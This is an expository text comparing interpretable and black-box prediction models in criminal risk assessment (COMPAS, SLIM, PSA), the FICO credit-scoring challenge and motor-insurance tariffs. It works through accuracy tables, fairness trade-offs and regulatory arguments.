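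The proof covers only lists built from the candidate conditions that the researchers supplied, with the penalty they chose, on the training data. It doesn't guarantee that the list will do best on new people. Angelino and colleagues also warn that their models are only for prediction and shouldn't be used to make policy, because they aren't causal and don't account for the different harms of releasing a dangerous person and detaining a harmless one. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data failed because it wasn't causal.

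### Adding up points

Criminologists have long preferred another kind of readable model, the scoring system, which adds a few whole-number points and compares the sum with a threshold. They used to choose the points by judgment, or by rounding the weights of a logistic regression. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, used an algorithm called SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model) to find them directly. SLIM predicts an arrest if

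λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … > λ₀

where each x is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if not, each λ on the left is the number of points for that condition, and λ₀ is the threshold. Like CORELS, it minimises the error rate plus a penalty for size. In this study the points had to be whole numbers from −10 to 10, and no more than eight conditions could carry any. The restriction to whole numbers makes the problem much harder to solve. The researchers gave the solver four hours for each model, where ordinary logistic regression takes seconds.

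One model predicts that a released prisoner will be arrested for any offence within three years if their total score is above 1.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 2 |
| A prior arrest for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) | 1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A man who leaves prison at 45 with six prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, gets 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 points, so the model predicts an arrest. If his lawyer shows that the misdemeanour arrest was somebody else's, his total drops to 1 and the prediction changes. For a man of 30 with the same record, the total would drop from 3 to 2 and the prediction would stay the same. Rodriguez needed to be able to work out the effect of a correction in this way.

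On new cases, the model flagged 76.6% of the prisoners who were later arrested and 44.5% of those who were not. Since 59% of these prisoners were arrested, the model would flag about 63 out of every 100, including 18 who would not be arrested.

A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces a probability instead of a yes or no. Wang and colleagues used it on the Broward data and got a table with three conditions, each worth one point: being 31 or younger, having at least four prior misdemeanour charges, and having been charged with something in the last three years. The probability of a new charge within two years is

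p = 1/(1 + e^−(score − 2))

which comes to 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. A person of 31 with one recent charge has a predicted risk of 50%. A person of 32 with the same record has a predicted risk of 27%. Nobody believes that a birthday halves the danger, and an additive model with a smooth age curve would avoid the jump. Such jumps are part of the price of a model that fits on an index card.

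Points make it easier to account for facts outside the database. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone who sees four points for past drug arrests might subtract three for drug treatment. With a secret score, a judge can't tell how much to adjust. Rudin says that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and leaves judges to combine it with the score somehow, and she suspects that many judges don't know this.

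### How well the readable models predict

Zeng and colleagues tested SLIM on data from 33,796 prisoners released in 15 states in 1994, using 48 yes-or-no inputs such as age, past arrests and time served. They compared it with eight other methods on six kinds of arrest, and trained each method at 19 different balances between missed arrests and false alarms. They tested the resulting 1,026 models on the third of prisoners they had set aside. The table gives the AUC for SLIM, for the best of the other methods, and for CART, a greedy decision-tree algorithm from 1984.

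| Arrest within three years for | Share of prisoners | SLIM | Best other method | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

SLIM comes within 0.02 of the best method in every row except the last, which is based on only about 80 arrests in the test set. CART does much worse, and for the rarest crimes it is no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues blame its greedy training and think better-optimised trees might avoid the problem. A comparison that used CART to represent all readable models would have shown a large loss of accuracy that SLIM mostly avoids.

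Wang and colleagues worked with newer records and with tools that courts were using. In Broward, they kept only people for whom they could also calculate the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an openly published scoring system, which left 1,954. Their Kentucky dataset has 250,778 people. The table shows the AUC for predicting any new offence within two years. XGBoost is a program for training boosted trees.

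| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| CART | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not available |

The Broward figures varied by about 0.02 from one test group to another, so most of the differences in that column could be chance. Even so, they make it hard to argue that COMPAS's performance justified its secrecy. The Kentucky figures are more informative because they varied by only about 0.004. There the Explainable Boosting Machine, the additive model from the pneumonia case, trails XGBoost by 0.008, and RiskSLIM trails it by 0.051. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best interpretable models do about as well as black boxes. That is fair for the Explainable Boosting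 Machine, which takes dozens of charts to display, but RiskSLIM's three-line table performs noticeably worse. Its only conditions are having at least two, three or five prior arrests, so it can sort a quarter of a million people into just four groups.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with members of the public making predictions without a model. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), who repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, report that 400 people recruited online for the original study each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, nearly matched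 COMPAS.

Lin and colleagues got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but in three other datasets the algorithms did better than people. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom work for the federal courts' administrative office, argued in a rejoinder that the algorithm is more accurate than individual people and that only the pooled guesses of a group of 20 match it. These replies defend the use of algorithms in general, but they don't challenge the finding about the two-input model, which is itself a readable algorithm.

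### Moving a model from one place to another

States often adopt risk tools built elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested this practice by training models on data from one of their two study locations and applying them in the other, using only the inputs that both datasets share.

| Model | Trained and tested in Broward | Kentucky model in Broward | Trained and tested in Kentucky | Broward model in Kentucky |
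|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |
| CART | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.626 |

Every model got worse, usually by 0.04 to 0.07, and CART lost 0.12 when moved from Florida to Kentucky. These losses are larger than most of the gaps between readable and unreadable models trained in the same place. The source of the training data may therefore matter more to a court choosing a tool than whether the model is readable.

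Interpretable models perform no better than others when moved to a new place, but they make it easier to see what went wrong. The Broward table gives a point for being 31 or younger, while the Kentucky table doesn't include age. Wang and colleagues found that reoffending peaks between 18 and 29 in Broward County and in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. Part of the loss in performance may also come from differences in the records, since the Broward data include every charge and the Kentucky data only those that led to a conviction.

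The same results complicate the comparison with COMPAS. The three-rule list, the two-input model and the models of Wang and colleagues were all trained on data from Broward defendants. COMPAS was developed elsewhere, and its general score seems to have been designed for people on parole, not people awaiting trial. Its AUC of 0.631 is slightly higher than those of the imported Kentucky models in Broward. Some of the local models' advantage may therefore come from training on Broward data. This is a reason to train a new model in each place, which is easier when the method is public.

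### Rudin's case for using only interpretable models

Rudin draws on these results in a general argument about high-stakes decisions. She says many people accept black boxes because they assume that more interpretable models are less accurate. Her example is a chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and no data behind it. Rudin argues that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on properly prepared structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age and prior arrests. She suggests this is because such data usually allow many models of similar accuracy, some of which are likely to be simple.

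She adds that readable models can end up more accurate, because people who understand a model can fix the data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models, finding mistakes in the records and preparing the data again produced much larger gains. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure this benefit.

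If a readable model predicts just as well, a black box has only disadvantages. Explanations of it may be wrong, someone has to fill in a long form, and there is no clear way to add outside facts. Rudin thinks black boxes survive largely because they are profitable. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but nobody would pay for three rules they could memorise. The company also doesn't suffer when a typing error keeps someone in prison.

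She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that the stronger rule could discourage companies from working on useful problems if governments applied it too widely.

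The Kentucky figures show why the definition of "same performance" would matter. The Explainable Boosting Machine's deficit of 0.008 is small, but with so many people in the data it probably isn't due to chance. The court could use XGBoost if the phrase were read strictly, but not if a difference of up to 0.01 counted as the same. The weaker version avoids this problem because it only requires the figures to be public.

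### Objections

Responding to Dressel and Farid, equivant said that describing COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs was highly misleading. If so, the contrast between 137 inputs and two, or between "130+ factors" and three rules, is much smaller than critics suggested. The company also suspected that the researchers had developed and tested their two-input model on the same sample, which would make it look better than it is. It took the near-tie between the two models as evidence that COMPAS works, and said that the tool meets an accepted AUC standard of 0.70 for criminal justice. Wang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.631 for COMPAS in their Broward sample.

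The company's correction that the model has only six inputs weakens the criticism that it is bloated, but strengthens the criticism that it is secret, because defendants could easily check such a small model if they were allowed to see it. As a business, equivant has an obvious reason to keep it secret. Another common defence of secrecy is that people would game a published formula. This argument is weak for age and criminal record, which a defendant can't change before a hearing, but stronger for questions about friends and drug use.

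Another objection is that reoffending is hard for any model to predict, so a tie between a simple and a complex model here proves little about other fields. The AUCs for Broward County are mostly between 0.60 and 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scientific American reported that the two sides in the dispute over human and algorithmic forecasts agreed only that neither kind is close to perfect. When the inputs contain so little information about the outcome, a complex model has few extra patterns to find. The result could be different for a task with more informative inputs.

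A 2021 forecasting contest run by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, illustrates the difficulty. Entrants received records of more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia and estimated each person's probability of arrest over three years. Some prizes also rewarded similar false-alarm rates for black and white parolees, counting a forecast of at least 50% as a false alarm if the person was not arrested. In *A Note on the Multiplicative Fairness Score in the NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, Mohler and Porter (2021) tried methods from plain regression to boosted trees on the first-year task, where 29% of people were arrested. No method beat capping every forecast just below 50%, which eliminates false alarms by putting everyone on the same side of the boundary but identifies nobody as likely to be arrested.

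This objection limits Rudin's general claim more than her conclusion about courts. If no available model predicts reoffending well, a court gains little from a complex one and has more reason to want a model whose weaknesses the judge can see.

A simple rule can be unjust. The first of the three rules predicts arrest for every man of 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record, while a woman of the same age with no record gets the opposite prediction. Rudin lists sex as an optional input, so a court could ask for a version without it. The sociologist Ernest Burgess's simple 1928 scoring system, one of the earliest in American criminal justice, counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. Prior arrests raise a similar concern, because they depend partly on where the police patrol. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in Kentucky by counting only charges that led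 to convictions.

People can argue about these questions in specific terms when the boundary is visible, even though seeing it doesn't settle them. A defence lawyer can object to the rule about young men, and a legislature can decide that an offence should stop counting after ten years. With COMPAS, they would first have to find out whether such a rule exists.

### What courts and prisons publish about their tools

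Most American risk tools are less secret than COMPAS. In 2020, Wang and colleagues listed Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Wyoming and New Mexico as users of COMPAS. New Jersey, Arizona, Kentucky, Chicago and Houston used the PSA, and other states used tools such as the Ohio Risk Assessment System. The Justice Department developed a scoring system called PATTERN under the First Step Act of 2018. The federal Bureau of Prisons uses it to help decide which prisoners can use time credits towards early release. The government publishes PATTERN's questions, points and cut-offs.

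The PSA's score for new criminal activity has seven inputs. Being 22 or younger adds two points, a pending charge adds three, and a previous sentence of incarceration adds two. A prior misdemeanour conviction and a prior felony conviction add one each. Violent convictions can add up to two points in total, as can recent failures to appear in court. A table then converts the total score, which can reach 13, to a scale from 1 to 6.

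A woman of 30 with a misdemeanour conviction, a past sentence of incarceration and one recent failure to appear has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 points, which is a 3 on the final scale. If a clerk wrongly records a pending charge, her total rises to 7 and her final score to 5, and her lawyer can show the court exactly how the mistake changed her score. If the clerk instead records a second failure to appear, her total rises to 5 and her final score to 4. If she had started with 5 points, that same mistake would have left her final score at 4, so her lawyer would not need to contest it.

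## The FICO home-equity challenge: what interpretability costs in credit scoring

Credit scoring is a harder test for interpretable models than predicting reoffending, because the inputs predict the outcome better. Most of the credit models below have AUCs between 0.73 and 0.87, well above the Broward County figures.

### Scorecards and monotonicity

Lenders have long used a readable model called a scorecard. It divides each input into ranges, or bins, assigns points to each bin, and adds up the applicant's points. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) note in *How Simple Can It Get?* that binning makes a scorecard easier to understand and review. Developers typically set the points by fitting a logistic regression in which every bin is a separate yes-or-no input. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) report in *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* that the credit-scoring company FICO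 gives interpretability as one of its main reasons for using logistic regression.

In the fictional loan model, each percentage point of debt ratio added 0.05 to the log-odds, however high the ratio already was. A scorecard could instead add nothing for ratios under 20%, 0.6 for ratios from 20% to 35%, and 1.5 for ratios above that. A scorecard like this is an additive model whose curves are step functions.

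Lenders also require monotonicity, which means that predicted risk may move in only one direction as an input gets worse. For example, more missed payments must never improve a score. Without this constraint, a model can learn chance patterns in the data. If the few borrowers with four missed payments happened to repay more often than those with three, the model would give people a better score for missing a fourth. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe a model that rates someone as riskier for having a longer credit history. They warn that such a model could produce baffling reasons for a refusal and even break fair-lending rules.

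Monotonicity also simplifies the decision boundary. If an applicant's missed payments increase and nothing else changes, the decision can switch from acceptance to refusal but never back.

### The 2018 challenge

In 2018 FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and academics from five universities, as Data Science Central reported. Entrants received anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on their house. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) lists 10,459 records with 23 inputs each, for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000. Entrants had to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, so these were unusually risky borrowers. FICO also specified which inputs had to have a monotonic effect.

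Accounts of the challenge's rules differ. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, a summary of an article by Rudin and a co-author, says that entrants were supposed to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team broke the rules by submitting an interpretable model. That team was mainly from Duke University and included Rudin. Its own paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), says only that the guidelines asked for explanations and didn't necessarily require an interpretable model. The team suspected that an interpretable model would benefit FICO's customers more than FICO itself, which might prefer to keep a "secret sauce".

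FICO announced winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), which describes IBM's winning entry, reports that FICO gave data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. This is close to a test of what Lipton calls simulatability. It rewards a model whose predictions people can anticipate, but it doesn't show whether they would notice when the model is wrong.

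### Duke's two-layer model

The Duke team sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups, called subscales, with one to four related inputs in each. One subscale, for example, covers the ages of the applicant's oldest and newest accounts and the average age of all accounts. Each subscale is a small scorecard that produces its own probability of default:

r_k = σ(b_k + the sum of the points for the inputs in subscale k)

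Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same function that turned log-odds into a probability in the fictional loan model, and b_k is a constant. A second layer combines the ten probabilities:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The simplest subscale has one input, the "external risk estimate", a number that combines other markers of risk. A higher estimate means a safer borrower. The table shows how the points accumulate.

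| External risk estimate | Points added on reaching this bin | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| 81 or more | −1.094 | −1.094 |
| 76 to 80 | +0.768 | −0.326 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.595 | 0.269 |
| 64 to 70 | +0.748 | 1.017 |
| Below 64 | +0.782 | 1.799 |

Everyone with a known estimate starts at −1.094. Falling below 81 adds 0.768, falling below 76 adds another 0.595, and so on. The training procedure prevents these additions from being negative, so the total can never fall as the estimate gets worse. The second-layer weights α can't be negative either, so the final risk is also monotonic.

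An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799 points, which this subscale converts to a risk of 81.9%. That implies a constant of about −0.29, so an applicant with an estimate of 81 or more would have a subscale risk of about 20%.

The second layer makes the model slightly harder to read than an ordinary scorecard. Adding half a point raises a subscale's risk to 62% if it was 50%, but only to 97% if it was already 95%. The effect of a late payment therefore depends on the other inputs in its subscale. The subscales still add up independently, so a person can study them one at a time.

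To explain a decision, the team's software picks the two subscales that contribute most and the two most important conditions in each. In one demonstration, the model gives an applicant a 95.2% risk of default, mainly because of late payments and short-lived accounts. Two of the four conditions listed are that the average account age is 48 months or less and that it is 69 months or less. The second is redundant because one-sided bins overlap. The software also finds rules that hold for every past case they cover. For instance, the model predicted high risk for all 700 people who had an external risk estimate below 63 and were using more than 73% of their revolving credit.

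The table shows an applicant exactly how the external risk estimate affects the decision, but not how the estimate was calculated. A fully readable model can therefore still depend on an input that the applicant can't understand.

### IBM's two rules

IBM's entry was much smaller, with two rules of three conditions each. It makes one prediction if all three conditions of either rule hold and the opposite prediction otherwise, a form that logicians call an OR of ANDs. The order of the rules doesn't matter, unlike in the three-rule list for Broward County.

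*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) describes the method that found the rules. The method chooses rules by balancing errors against rule length. The number of possible combinations of conditions grows exponentially, so the algorithm doesn't list them all. It uses column generation, a standard technique for such optimisation problems, which starts with a few candidate rules and repeatedly searches for another that would improve the solution. It also calculates a limit on how much better the best possible set of rules could do on the training data. On seven of the 15 datasets tested, the method offered a better trade-off between accuracy and simplicity than three recent alternatives.

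Arya and colleagues report that the two rules, which together use six conditions, were 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The rules therefore classified about two fewer applicants correctly out of every 100.

### The entries beside black boxes

The Duke team later compared its model with many others on the same data. It ran most of them twice, once with the original inputs and once with the bins it had created for its own model. The table gives averages over ten test groups, and the accuracy column refers to binned inputs.

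| Model | Accuracy | AUC, binned inputs | AUC, original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke two-layer model | 73.8% | 0.806 | – |
| The same with a single layer | 73.6% | 0.805 | – |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 | 0.744 |
| IBM's rule method | 71.1% | 0.621 | – |

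AUCs typically varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between test groups, so the top five models are effectively tied. The single-layer version performs as well as the two-layer one, so the reason to add the second layer is readability.

The AUC for IBM's method looks too low. When a model outputs only yes or no, and the two classes are about equally common, its AUC should be close to its accuracy, or about 0.71 here. Accuracy is the safer comparison. But two rules can only divide applicants into two groups, and a lender that wants to charge riskier borrowers more, or to tighten its threshold in a recession, needs a finer ranking.

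FICO found in its own research that the main benefit of machine learning was producing highly predictive models quickly, but that these models were opaque. As a compromise, it recommended using machine learning to help experts build scorecards faster. This advice also suits FICO's business, since it earns money from expert-built scores.

### Two studies from 2026

More recent data are less favourable to simple models. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe; 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, a gap of 0.058.

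The neural network also treated groups less equally than logistic regression did. Alcarva measured this with the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the approval rate of a disadvantaged group by that of other applicants. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of the disadvantaged group with the first model and 35% with the second. Neither model used sensitive characteristics as inputs. Different default rates don't fully explain the disparity, because even among applicants who would have repaid, logistic regression's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group.

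Alcarva then adjusted the training. One method, adversarial debiasing, penalises a model if a second model can predict an applicant's group from its output. It raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, both better than the unadjusted logistic regression's.

The logistic regression baseline calls for caution because its predicted probabilities seem to have been badly off. Its Brier score was 0.162. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Giving every applicant the same 15.2% risk would score about 0.129. The model ranked applicants reasonably well, but a lender that compared its probabilities with a fixed threshold would have made poor decisions.

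Lumadjeng and colleagues studied a different problem, that a transparent model can be too long to read. They started with an equation that multiplies an applicant's inputs together, each raised to a power that the algorithm learns. The equation for one loan dataset had 42 inputs. They simplified it by first dropping the inputs with the smallest powers, and then turning the rest into a rule, a scorecard or a count of warning signs.

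In the worked example, three inputs remain: credit utilisation with a power of 1.4, months in employment with −0.9, and age with −0.4. The scorecard scales these powers to a maximum of 5 and rounds them, giving 5 points for high utilisation, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for being young. It flags anyone with at least 6 points, while the count flags anyone with at least two warning signs. An applicant with high utilisation and a short time in employment has 8 points and two signs, so both flag them. A young applicant with a short time in employment but low utilisation also has two signs but only 4 points, so only the count flags them.

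Across four financial datasets, dropping inputs barely reduced predictive performance. Further simplification often changed the ranking of applicants more than it reduced performance. Lumadjeng and colleagues give a formula that predicts this change in ranking when a rule keeps only the direction of each effect. If the rule's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the original scores and the data have a suitably regular distribution, the rule reverses the order of about one pair of applicants in seven. Two models can therefore perform equally well for the lender and still refuse different people. Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified versions easier to read, but their preferences varied with their professional background.

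### Why the gap varies

On the FICO data, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.011 with the original inputs, but the difference disappeared with binned inputs. Binning let logistic regression fit nonlinear effects, which it can't do by itself. It also helped XGBoost, even though XGBoost can find its own cut-offs, so the model was probably overfitting the original inputs and might have done better with more careful tuning.

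The Duke team expected a near-tie because each of the 23 inputs was already a meaningful summary of someone's credit history. Rudin makes the same argument about structured data in general. In effect, experts had already extracted many of the patterns that a complex model would otherwise be needed to find.

Engineering new inputs can make a model harder to understand. Unceta and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Spanish bank BBVA, describe how analysts create inputs by trial and error until logistic regression performs well. The resulting formula may be short, but its inputs can be complicated mixtures of the original facts. On BBVA mortgage data from Mexico, logistic regression was 72% accurate with the original inputs and 77% with engineered ones, while boosted trees reached 79% without engineered inputs. These figures are weak evidence about predictive power. Since 77% of the borrowers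 repaid, predicting repayment for everyone would have been as accurate as the engineered model. The test set also had only about 266 loans, so the two-point gap between the engineered model and boosted trees amounts to about five loans.

The amount of data probably matters too. With 10,000 cases and 23 inputs, a complex model can't easily distinguish a real interaction between inputs from a coincidence. With hundreds of thousands of cases and hundreds of inputs, there are more interactions to find and more evidence for each one. The sources don't separate the effect of more cases from the effect of more inputs, because credit datasets with more cases also tend to have more inputs.

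The gap also depends on which interpretable model is used for the comparison. Alcarva used logistic regression, and an additive model might have closed part of the 0.058 gap. In Kentucky, the Explainable Boosting Machine closed a little under half of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost.

### What an AUC gap means in loans

In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) of FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, express a difference in model performance in terms of loans. They tested models on credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. With the same credit bureau data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8653 and XGBoost scored 0.0178 higher.

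They then simulated a cautious lender that approves only applicants with a predicted default risk of 3% or less. Logistic regression approved 65.18% of applicants, and XGBoost approved 2.5 percentage points more. The share of eventual defaulters who got approved was at least 9% lower with XGBoost. Zhao and Cochran calculate that the same relative increase in approvals across all American lending at similar cut-offs would mean roughly two million more credit cards and 152,000 more mortgages a year.

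At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders use, the better model approved only slightly more people or even fewer, but it screened out a larger share of those who would default. The value of an AUC gap therefore depends on the lender's threshold, so multiplying these figures won't convert Alcarva's 0.058 into a number of loans.

Several features of the study may affect the estimate. The sample contains few people with little or no credit history and leans towards people with high incomes and good scores. Everyone in it had managed to open an account, so it can't show directly how the models would treat people lenders usually refuse. Two large lenders, JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, funded the work. Zhao and Cochran compared XGBoost only with logistic regression, so their figures measure the loss from using the traditional method, which may be larger than the loss from using the best readable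 one.

### The economists' case for complex models

Economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that a rule requiring simple models can leave both lenders and the public worse off. They model the problem as a game between a regulator and a lender. The lender wants the most accurate predictions. The regulator also has other goals, such as equal treatment of groups or limiting losses in a recession, and can't fully understand a complex model.

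The regulator can either restrict the lender to a linear model with a few inputs, which the regulator can read and control completely, or allow any model and check a simplified description of it. To get this description, the regulator fits a linear regression to the model's predictions using a few chosen inputs, then requires the weights to match values it has set. The lender follows the regulator's wishes on the part of the model the description covers, but can still pursue its own aims in the rest.

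Let f be the lender's ideal model, f* the regulator's ideal model, and x′β a weighted sum of the few inputs that the regulator can follow. Blattner and colleagues prove that the second option is better for the regulator exactly when

min E[(f − f* − x′β)²] < min E[(f* − x′β)²]

where each side uses the weights β that make it as small as possible, and the two sides may use different inputs. The left side is the part of the disagreement that a short description misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model misses. Complex models win if the disagreement is easier to describe than the ideal model.

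Blattner and colleagues give the example of having a home equity line of credit, which might be a sign of safety in normal times and of danger in a recession. If the two sides disagree only about this input, a description that includes it captures the whole disagreement, even if the model has hundreds of other inputs. A description based on past defaults would miss the disagreement, although past defaults may explain more of the model's predictions overall. The researchers therefore recommend "targeted" explanations, which use the inputs that best predict the disagreement, over general-purpose ones, which use the inputs that best summarise the model.

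They tested the idea on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was a set of boosted trees with 518 inputs, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The table shows how much higher the approval rate was for non-minority applicants, and the average squared prediction error.

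| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The complex model with a targeted explanation was more accurate and more equal than either simple model. The constraint worked by changing how much certain inputs could count. With the general explanation, for example, the weight on the percentage of accounts with a late payment fell from 0.256 to 0.143. If two people's percentages differed by 10 points, this reduced the resulting gap in their predicted risk by 1.1 points.

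In a second test, the hypothetical regulator worried only about a recession. The complex model with a targeted explanation had a smaller error in the recession than the regulator's preferred simple model. In good times, the complex model also approved more of the people who would repay (89% versus 88%) and fewer of those who would default (56% versus 63%).

### The reply

The comparison puts simple models at a disadvantage, because a linear regression with five inputs is far cruder than anything in the FICO challenge. Duke's model uses binned curves for all 23 of its inputs. A binned additive model is a linear model with many yes-or-no inputs, so the right side of the theorem's inequality shrinks when the regulator can read more bins. If a readable model comes close enough to the regulator's ideal, the inequality reverses and the restriction becomes the better policy. With 518 inputs, however,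 such a model might need hundreds of charts.

Targeted explanations also require the regulator to know what to look for. A regulator that suspects racial disparities can choose inputs that reveal them, but it would have had no reason to choose asthma in the pneumonia model, where researchers found the error because they could read every rule. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that bias is much harder to detect in a black box, and that explaining a black box can give it authority it doesn't deserve. The regulator's summary is also little help to a refused applicant, because it describes the model's average behaviour and leaves the lender free to determine the rest of that behaviour.

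Reading a model doesn't replace measuring its results either, as the disparity in Alcarva's logistic regression shows. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) group rules and checks by whether they apply before training, between training and use, or once the model is in use. A ban on complex models applies at the first stage and an explanation test at the second. At the third, a regulator can compare a lender's actual approvals and defaults across groups, whichever kind of model the lender uses.

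## Motor insurance: replacing a black-box price with a readable tariff

A car insurer usually has to set a price, whereas a lender mostly decides between yes and no. The insurer calculates the price using a set of rules called a tariff. It predicts how many claims a driver will make in a year (the frequency) and what the average claim will cost (the severity), multiplies the two, and adds its expenses and profit. For example, a driver with an expected 0.06 claims a year at €2,000 each costs the insurer an average of €120 a year in claims.

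A traditional tariff sorts drivers into cells, such as young drivers in one region with a low annual mileage. Everyone in a cell pays the same price. The tariff has many boundaries between cells, and a small change in a driver's details at any of them makes the price jump.

Insurers also make yes-or-no decisions. They decide whether to offer cover in underwriting, and whether to pay a claim or investigate it for fraud in claims handling. Each decision has a boundary like a loan model's. An insurer can also create a boundary from a tariff by refusing everyone whose predicted claim frequency exceeds a threshold.

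### A tariff as a table of multipliers

The standard pricing model is the generalised linear model (GLM), a family that includes logistic regression. For claim counts, insurers often use a type called Poisson regression, which adds up effects on the logarithm of the frequency. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so the prediction becomes

expected claims = t × exp(β₀) × exp(β₁x₁) × exp(β₂x₂) × …

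where t is the fraction of the year for which the driver has cover, exp(β₀) is a baseline frequency, and each other factor is a multiplier for one characteristic.

*When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) gives the coefficients of such a model for a Norwegian portfolio of 183,999 policyholders. The baseline is 0.09 claims a year, for an older man in a middling region with no mileage limit. The table shows the other coefficients as multipliers.

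| Characteristic | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Young driver | 1.09 |
| Limit of 8,000 km a year | 0.47 |
| Limit of 12,000 km | 0.54 |
| Limit of 16,000 km | 0.60 |
| Limit of 20,000 km | 0.72 |
| Limit of 30,000 km | 0.82 |
| Two lowest-risk regions | 0.84 |
| Next-lowest region | 0.95 |
| Highest-risk region | 1.26 |
| Highest-risk region with a limit of 16,000 km or less, or one of the three lowest-risk regions with no limit | 0.92 |

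A young man in the highest-risk region with a limit of 12,000 km has an expected frequency of 0.09 × 1.09 × 0.54 × 1.26 × 0.92, or about 0.062 claims a year. At €2,000 a claim, his expected cost is €124 a year. Raising his limit to 16,000 km brings the cost to €139, and raising it to 20,000 km brings it to €180. The second increase is much larger because he also loses the 0.92 correction in the last row.

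With two age groups, six distance options and four groups of regions, the tariff has 48 cells, so the insurer could print every possible price on one page. If the insurer refused anyone with an expected frequency above 0.12, the only men it would turn away are young men with no distance limit in the highest-risk region.

The fitted model also has a multiplier of 1.72 for women. Henckaerts and colleagues note that EU rules from 2012 stopped insurers from using sex to set prices. An EU insurer would have to refit the model without that variable, because charging everyone the men's price would bring in too little money.

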